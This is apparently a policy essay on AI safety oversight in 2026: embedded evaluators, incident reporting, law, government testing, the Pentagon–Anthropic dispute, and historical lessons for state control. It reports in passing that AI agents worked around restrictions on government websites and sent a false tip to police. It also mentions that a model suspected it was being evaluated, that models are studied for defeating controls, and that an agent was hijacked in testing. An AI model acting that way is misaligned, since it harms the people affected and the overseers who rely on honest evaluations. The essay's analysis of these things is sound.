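The other openly borrowed practice comes from banking. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced the first team, from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The two companies' arrangements differ a good deal.

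| Assessor and host | Work | Size or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of models and practices | Six staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to defeat their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential details removed at OpenAI's request |
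| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Focused on one run at first | Publishes its own findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks | Publishes its own findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Continuing | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

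METR's terms with AI companies have improved quickly. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. At Anthropic, METR can publish without permission, a point Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

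The first large report under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also showed the limits of those terms. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That information is reasonable to protect, and METR was allowed to list what it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as they do with the military's privileged accident reports.

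Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, and two days later NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

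Under the interview terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Accident investigators have often learned most from staff who contradicted the official account, as in the Starliner investigation, and the confirmation requirement makes such testimony hard to use. By early December, Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

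Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the banking comparison altogether. Gyges objects that METR has social ties to AI company staff and shares a research centre with some of them, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. The ties are a fair concern, though METR discloses them itself and its May review was not what a captured evaluator would write. Anthropic's power to end access is the most serious objection. A bank examiner is a public official whom the bank cannot remove and who can recommend penalties, whereas assessors at AI companies can see what the companies do but have no authority over them.

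### Reporting and investigating incidents

Both companies now disclose incidents that they could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI published six on 16 September and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed. The nuclear industry's advisers also wanted errors to get this attention when they had no consequences.

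People affected by AI incidents have sometimes learned of them late. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website of Medicare statistics, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

Anthropic had a similar delay in reporting an incident. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a small version of Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but the police said the two-month delay in detecting and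 reporting the tip was "unacceptable".

A company may report an incident late partly because it was slow to notice it, but that is still a weakness in its safety practice. Before the TWA crash near Dulles, United had warned its own pilots, and other airlines never heard the warning. AI companies train similar models in similar ways, so a report of one company's June incident may be a useful warning to the others in July and much less useful in October.

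No independent body investigates AI accidents the way the NTSB investigates air crashes. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and let METR and Redwood Research publish their own reports. Many companies would be less open, but OpenAI chose the investigators, and it later fired an employee who said the reason was his dealings with one of them. The Senate has opened an inquiry. Its committees can demand documents, but they have no permanent technical staff for such work.

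### What the law requires

Most of these practices are voluntary. OpenAI (2026) ties its public governance framework to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Practice | California's law | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineering judgement | No requirement | Companies assign people to oversee and check how they manage risk |
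| Qualification testing | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risk | Tests before release, usually including outside evaluators |
| Written hazard analysis | A published framework, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new frontier model | A safety report to the EU's AI Office |
| Formal readiness review | Companies publish how they make the decision | The company itself decides that the risk is acceptable |
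| Incident reporting | Critical incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protected dissent | Protection for safety staff who warn officials or certain colleagues | No retaliation against staff who warn the authorities |
| Independent accident investigation | No requirement | No requirement |

California's law mostly requires companies to publish a plan and follow it, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law defines a critical incident mainly by deaths, injuries and sharply higher risk of a catastrophe, so it would probably cover few of the incidents of 2026.

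The whistleblower rule protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to act. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR, a gap that is relevant to the OpenAI dismissals.

### Federal testing of AI models

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, test their new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and directed it towards national security. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model, including the American and British institutes, early versions as well as the release candidates.

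Government testers can find security flaws that a company has missed. In 2025, CAISI staff found two in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. By combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the model, the staff could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI had tested the product itself, but finding these flaws required people with different skills. The company fixed the flaws within one working day of hearing about them.

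On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up classified benchmarking of AI models' cyber abilities. The secrecy is easy to defend, because a public list of what each model can break into would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are good or whether anyone acts on the results. Sagan made the same complaint about the nuclear arsenal. A benchmark also measures what a model can do when asked, while the trouble in the Hugging Face incident a month later was what the agents did without being asked.

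Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By August both were also going through a voluntary federal review, but the government had not published the details, according to Axios. These arrangements can encourage good practice, but they don't give anyone in government the power to refuse approval, which NASA had over Crew Dragon and the FAA has over every airliner.

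### Whether the government could do more

If Congress gave the government that power now, the government would have few people to use it. Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024. METR, a nonprofit with a narrower job, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The institute's first director left in February 2025, and its name and priorities changed a few months later, so it has had little chance to build the institutional memory that the Aerospace Corporation provides for military launches.

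Low pay makes it harder for the government to recruit AI experts. Most federal salaries stop at about $200,000, and experienced researchers at frontier companies earn several times that. Intelligence agencies have skilled cyber staff, but they are less likely to have people who have trained a frontier model and know how training goes wrong. The government also needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and a lot of computing power to test them.

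The FAA faced a similar shortage and delegated much of its checking to Boeing's employees. An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, most likely to the same evaluators that now work inside the companies. That could work if the regulator chose the evaluators, guaranteed their access, and had enough experts of its own to know when an evaluator was wrong.

OpenAI's own policy paper calls for stronger public bodies to evaluate models before release, and for laws that require developers to meet security standards. The request is not purely public-spirited, since a large company may gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, but it leaves governments with one less excuse for not building the capacity to evaluate models.

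### The Department of War and Anthropic

The government's biggest dispute with an AI company in 2026 was over how the state may use a model it has bought. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified military networks when the dispute began. Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

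The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 27 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The same day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department. The company accepted all lawful uses but said that its contract kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

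Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling decided who was right. By the autumn, relations had recovered enough for Anthropic to sign the White House accord.

The department's argument about democratic control is strong, because a private company that could overrule the military on policy would be accountable only to its owners. But the warning about autonomous weapons was also an engineering judgement from the people who knew the product best, and the state responded with a penalty that could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract. NASA's managers, by contrast, only argued with the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Other suppliers will have noticed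 the penalty, whatever the courts decide.

Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, which the company said it could not do. On 5 June the president issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies that bars vendors from disabling the systems they supply.

The rule is understandable, because a commander can't rely on equipment that its maker might switch off. In Hart and colleagues' terms, it moves residual control from the firm to the state, whoever built the system. But the ability to stop a system centrally is also one of the main protections that OpenAI added after its September failure. If a supplier discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in military use, it will have to persuade an official to turn the model off. That official will need monitoring and technical advice as good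 as the company's, and secrecy will keep most outside evaluators away.

### Britain and China

Britain has put more into testing than the United States has, but it has about as little power to act on the results. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and companies voluntarily give it early access to models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute's finding weakens the evidence from every test of this kind, including Anthropic's own, but the institute can't stop a release. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should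 come first.

China has the legal power that Britain lacks. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the required testing is for prohibited content, including political content, so a model could pass and still be poorly contained during training. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. They would govern who may receive a model abroad but do little to check how its developer had tested it.

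## What the record predicts if control of frontier AI shifts

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made state control of AI companies an ordinary political question. People now argue over whether these companies should be publicly owned and how far state control has already gone. Few discuss testing, incident reports or the other practices that determine how safely an organisation works. The record of other industries is most useful for understanding these practices.

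### For and against public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not control. After some readers took the column as a plan to buy those owners out, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry in the interests of national defence. He also attacks a bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He reads the threshold as permission to hurt up to 50, which goes too far, since a limit on when regulators can block a model does not make smaller harms legal.

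The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders worry more about profit. They think investors have pulled OpenAI and Anthropic away from the public interest. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes a government takeover only if the companies fail financially. Public bodies like the national laboratories would do the research, utilities would run the computers, and staff would earn civil-service pay. Financial failure looks remote for now. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

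In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and "soft" ownership, in which the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important for competitive markets, and that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical ideas deserve support. He would accept broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Those he criticizes include Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials who have discussed buying stakes. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for the same idea.

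Thierer argues mainly about innovation and doesn't show that private firms are safer. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to supervise more rigorously than investors do, but Congress was supervising NASA before both shuttle disasters. Under government control, civil-service pay would also make it harder to keep the people who understand the models.

### Forecasts of state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he gives three main reasons: private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies, no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon, and commercial rivals will race when they ought to slow down. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for decisions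 that may change weekly. He admits he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

Aschenbrenner imagined a relationship between the government and AI labs like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. That model is less reassuring than he may have intended, because both companies built hardware that failed in the late 1990s, when their customer had stopped checking their work closely.

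*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) predicted that Washington would gain control gradually, through reporting rules, contracts, security demands and limits on customers, and would seldom need to own anything. Events since then fit that forecast fairly well. In July 2026 the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The government also temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after a warning that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that officials, AI companies and cloud providers improvised the decision because nobody had settled who may delay a model.

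But control has not grown steadily. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Much of this debate compares AI with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person enormous power, whether a president with launch codes or a chief executive releasing a model. She thinks it misleads in other ways, since a nuclear launch kills directly, whereas a released model does its harm later, through many users its developer may never meet.

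Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that Western governments would probably do more harm than good by merging their countries' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Western companies would stop racing each other, but China might speed up, and power would concentrate in one place. The most relevant argument for safety practices is that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Competitors sometimes examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and a single project would not face that pressure. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project shared between governments.

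### Predictions for four arrangements

The predictions below compare each arrangement with what AI companies were doing in late 2026. The confidence level is in brackets.

| Practice | Voluntary rules | Independent regulator | State as main customer | Classified state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent engineering judgement | Stays weak (high) | Improves slightly (moderate) | Improves if the state keeps its own experts (moderate) | Could go either way (low) |
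| Qualification testing | Holds for faults that customers notice (moderate) | Improves (low) | Improves for the state's own uses (moderate) | Holds (low) |
| Written hazard analysis | Holds, partly on paper (moderate) | Improves (moderate) | Improves (moderate) | Holds, with gaps between departments (moderate) |
| Formal readiness review | Weakens (low) | Improves (moderate) | Improves (moderate) | Holds (moderate) |
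| Incident reporting without blame | Weakens (low) | Improves (high) | Holds towards the customer, weakens towards others (moderate) | Weakens (high) |
| Protected dissent | Weakens (moderate) | Improves slightly (low) | Weakens (low) | Weakens (moderate) |
| Independent accident investigation | Stays absent (high) | Improves (high) | Stays with the customer (moderate) | Stays inside the state (high) |

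### Private firms under voluntary rules

Six AI companies signed the White House accord in September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

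Firms will probably keep testing for faults that would lose them customers. American reactors had somewhat fewer unplanned shutdowns after their owners lost guaranteed prices, but a later correction reduced the estimated effect, so confidence in this prediction is only moderate. Hazard analysis will probably continue at least on paper, as it did for the Nimrod aircraft. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that outsiders can sometimes improve such documents, which is a reason not to be more pessimistic about them.

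Readiness reviews will probably weaken when a rival is about to release something better. Microsoft put security ahead of new features in 2002 but had drifted away from that by 2023. However, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 at a commercially awkward time, so this prediction could easily be wrong. Incident reporting will probably weaken too, though that prediction could also easily be wrong. Before the TWA crash near Dulles, United warned only its own pilots of the danger, but AI companies have lately published more than they were required to.

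Independent judgement seems very likely to stay weak, because leaders benefit from keeping the final decision. Boeing managers could influence the pay of staff who did checks for the FAA, and AI companies' internal checkers don't have a similar regulator to support them. Boeing's staff also feared retaliation for raising problems. AI researchers may fear it too, but they can change jobs more easily, so this prediction deserves only moderate confidence. An independent investigator is unlikely to appear without a law. The nearest equivalent in computing, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lost its members in 2025.

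### Private firms under an independent regulator

A regulator that can withhold approval has the best record of the four arrangements, though most of the evidence comes from aviation. The predictions about reporting and investigation are the most secure. NASA's confidential reporting system and the independent NTSB have each lasted about fifty years. Reporting and investigation can both start before a new technology is completely understood. The reporting office should have no power to punish, since the FAA, which can penalize pilots, received no reports in the first six months of its own program.

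Hazard analysis should improve as it did for airliners, where manufacturers must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Readiness reviews should also carry more weight, because a regulator can stop a delivery, as the FAA can at Boeing. Confidence in both predictions is moderate because there is no agreed method for estimating AI's risks. The prediction about testing is less certain. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, lasted because aircraft software changes slowly, whereas AI models change quickly.

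Independent judgement would improve only slightly, since a regulator short of experts would have to rely on the companies' staff or on evaluators, as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. Dissent might improve less than the law intends, since Boeing's employees were afraid to speak up even though the company had a strong regulator.

Some legislators want to move in this direction. Hashim and colleagues describe California proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set minimum national rules.

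### The state as main customer

NASA's supervision of Crew Dragon is the best case for this arrangement. The agency made SpaceX document hazards and pass a review before each crewed flight, and it paid for extra parachute tests. After the 1999 launch failures, Air Force checks caught weak engine bearings before they could destroy a satellite. Hazard analysis, testing and readiness reviews should therefore improve for the AI systems the state buys. Confidence is moderate because NASA was also the customer for Starliner, which still flew with an unsolved thruster problem.

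A customer can judge its contractors' work independently only if it keeps enough experts. NASA cut its shuttle staff by more than half before the Columbia accident and saw less of its contractors' work. An AI company would probably tell its largest customer about faults, as SpaceX tells NASA, but a military customer might keep the reports from everyone else.

A dominant customer can also discourage dissent. Managers at Morton-Thiokol overruled their own engineers the night before the Challenger launch, after NASA objected to a delay. This is only one case, and an AI company with millions of other customers would find it easier to refuse such pressure. The customer would tend to remain responsible for investigating accidents and may be slow to call something an accident, as NASA was with Starliner.

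The improvement may also cover only the risks the customer cares about. SpaceX took great care to protect Dragon crews but less to protect its welders. A defence ministry would test whether a model works on the battlefield and follows orders, but it has less reason to test how the model affects the public. NSPM-11, which stops suppliers from disabling military AI systems, shows that reliability for the military already gets more attention than effects on the public.

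### Safety and secrecy in early nuclear weapons work

No country is publicly known to have run a classified frontier AI project, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but companies and universities did most of the work under contract.

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at the Manhattan Project's uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and water reduces the amount needed. The Army had not told the workers what they were making. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited and realised that the staff did not know how dangerous the enriched material would be in solution. His colleague Richard Feynman recalled telling the Army that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's engineers learned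 the physics. The officer in charge agreed within minutes, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Although Feynman told this as an entertaining story many years later, it shows that people can't analyse a hazard if nobody will tell them what it is.

A contractor's caution helped at Hanford, Washington, where the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors. DuPont insisted on 2,004 fuel channels when the physicists' design had about 1,500. In September 1944 the first reactor shut down soon after starting because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. The spare channels let DuPont add enough fuel to keep it running. This was a production problem rather than a safety problem, but it shows that independent judgement survived inside a secret state project because a firm brought the habit with it.

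The most famous accidents happened at Los Alamos and involved one ball of plutonium.

- On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around it at night, with only a guard for company, when he dropped one. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium and set off a brief chain reaction. He died 25 days later.
- The laboratory then called for at least two people at such experiments, two radiation monitors with audible signals, and a plan for emergencies.
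- On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment to seven colleagues. He held two halves of a metal shell apart with a screwdriver, without the spacers that should have kept them from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand only after Slotin's death, when it began operating the equipment from about a quarter of a mile away. Slotin had colleagues and instruments in the room, so the earlier rules did little to prevent his accident. He was an expert who had done the experiment many times, and his case resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA. Secrecy did not cause his death, since the physicists around him knew the danger well.

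Secrecy mattered more for people outside the weapons program. After the first atomic test, in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, recommended that nobody live within 150 miles of any future test site. In 1951 the government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas, and residents downwind had no way to know about Warren's advice.

Weapons designers developed strict rules. In 1968 the Pentagon limited the chance that a crash or fire would set off a nuclear explosion to one in a million per accident. But older bombs did not meet the standard. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of a weapon's safety equipment, warned about them in 1974, and some of the missiles that worried them most stayed on alert bombers until 1990. In 1961 a bomber had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer's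 later analysis, declassified in 2013, concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Outside review came late to state nuclear weapons programs. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report on the 1957 fire in a Windscale reactor that made plutonium for weapons, and the report stayed secret for thirty years. In the United States, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, more than forty years after the Manhattan Project. Its members and staff have security clearances and publish recommendations, which shows that outside review can coexist with secrecy, but they can't order changes.

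### A classified state project

Judging by this history, a secret AI project would probably keep formal readiness reviews and written rules, since military organisations are good at producing both. Hazard analysis would suffer where one team couldn't see another's work, as it did at Oak Ridge. Testing might become more thorough with state money, but the delay in replacing older bombs suggests that managers would not always act on the results. Independent judgement might or might not survive, depending on whether the project included an organisation as stubborn as DuPont.

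Incident reporting and outside investigation would very likely weaken, because the state could classify whatever embarrassed it. Goldsboro and Windscale support this, as does Sagan's work on the nuclear arsenal. Dissent would be harder too. In July 1945, seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. The Army kept the petition secret, and President Truman probably never saw it. A Common Dreams opinion piece opposing the race to outpace rivals in AI mentions that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. The petition is weaker evidence about safety objections, because it concerned the use of a weapon and not an engineering fault. The Army accepted safety objections quickly at Oak Ridge.

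Secrecy can also keep people from questioning a bad reason for hurrying. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). A classified AI project would similarly depend on intelligence about China that few people could challenge.

The main benefit of a single national project would be protection against theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If that is right, a careful company's precautions could do little good once a careless group stole its model. But Forethought argues that the government could provide or require stronger security at several companies, and that one national project might attract more determined attacks.

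### Moving towards the state

A government takeover of frontier AI would probably do the most damage in its first year or two. When the Army took over the air mail in 1934 with ten days' notice, its pilots had less practice than the airlines' pilots at flying on instruments. A government might also take over AI after a crisis, with as little time to prepare.

Much of what makes an AI company work is also unwritten. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on several years of technical work at such a company to imagine the government forcing one to remove a model's safeguards. In this scenario, senior alignment researchers leave first because they have strong convictions and enough money to resign. Reorganisation then slows the remaining safety work. Los Alamos lost safety specialists in a similar way. In 2011 technicians placed plutonium rods dangerously close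 together for a photograph, and most of the laboratory's specialists in preventing chain reactions soon left, frustrated with its managers. In 2013 the director halted much of the plutonium work.

Independent judgement and testing are likely to get worse at first if a state takes control of frontier AI, even if its intentions are good. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, because staff might stay if the transfer is negotiated and the pay is high. The Transportation Security Administration recruited screeners quickly by raising pay, but screeners need far less training than AI researchers.

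A state project could also escape rules that bind a company. Public power plants and water utilities break environmental law somewhat more often than private ones, and the Tennessee Valley Authority got Congress to exempt one of its dams. California's reporting law might not apply to a federal AI project.

### Moving away from the state

AI companies are already private, so a shift away from the state would mean that the government stopped testing models, dropped its conditions on access, or handed a public project to a firm. The damage from such changes tends to build up slowly. Testers and engineers leave and take their knowledge with them, but for some years nothing seems to go wrong. The Air Force, for example, had been reducing its role in rocket launches for more than a decade before the failures of 1998 and 1999.

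A move from state to private control isn't always harmful. Water systems had fewer violations after towns sold them to private companies, and fatal accidents on British railways kept falling after privatisation. Regulators stayed in place in both cases. We predict with moderate confidence that safety practices decline after such a move only when independent checking also ends.

If a private owner took over a formerly classified project, the project's accident records could stay secret. The new staff might then run the system without knowing how it had nearly failed.

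### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The warning about moves towards the state is stronger for AI because expertise is concentrated in firms. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) points out that the people, intellectual property and money behind AI are private, unlike those behind the Manhattan Project. NASA could judge a contractor in the 1960s because it had built rockets itself. A government that has never trained a frontier model would depend much more on what the company told it.

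Secrecy already affects private AI, which makes the predictions for the state as customer and for a classified project more likely to hold. Tucker reported in August 2026 that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures (*As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The Cairo Review doubts that keeping model evaluations classified is wise.

The speed of AI development weakens the case for a regulator. NASA aimed to review each hazard report for a new capsule within eight weeks, which is about 1.5 percent of the life of a capsule that flies for ten years. If an AI model stays competitive for six months, eight weeks is about 31 percent of that time. A company would strongly resist such a delay, and a later version might replace the model before the review ended. Regulators may do better to approve the developer's methods and monitor its work continuously, much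 as they license an airline without inspecting every flight in advance.

The short accident record weakens any prediction that depends on statistics. Suppose a regulator wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one model release in 1,000 leads to disaster. It would need about 3,000 releases without one, since

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

There will be too few releases of comparable AI models to judge safety from their track record alone, so near misses and failed safeguards will have to serve as evidence. Losing incident reports would therefore do even more harm in AI than it did in aviation.

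The last and most serious difference is how far a failure could spread. Most of the safety improvements in this history followed a disaster. NASA adopted systematic hazard analysis after the Apollo 1 fire, and the Air Force restored its checks after the launch failures of the late 1990s. The damage from those accidents was limited, so people could investigate them and change the rules. A failure of a frontier model might spread through thousands of computers or affect every customer who uses it. If the first large failure can't be contained, its lessons will come too late. This weakens the prediction that a regulator would improve safety over time, unless it can learn enough from small incidents.

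### Signs that a prediction is wrong

Some of these predictions could fail within a few years, and outsiders could check most of them.

- **Voluntary rules:** By the end of 2028, companies report serious incidents within about two weeks with no law requiring it, and safety staff can show cases in which they stopped a release against their leaders' wishes.
- **An independent regulator:** After three years it has never delayed or rejected a model, or its confidential reporting office receives almost no reports. Either would suggest that the aviation model had carried over only on paper.
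- **The state as main customer:** Government engineers find no more faults in the models the state buys than companies find in their ordinary products. The prediction about dissent would fail if suppliers' staff regularly objected to the customer's plans and kept their jobs.
- **A classified project:** Cleared outsiders publish critical findings within a year of an accident, and the project acts on them.
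- **A move towards the state:** In the first year, alignment researchers leave no faster than other staff, and outside evaluators keep their access.
- **A move away from the state:** The government cuts its testing staff sharply, independent checks disappear, and five years later companies still catch as many faults before release as they did before the cuts.
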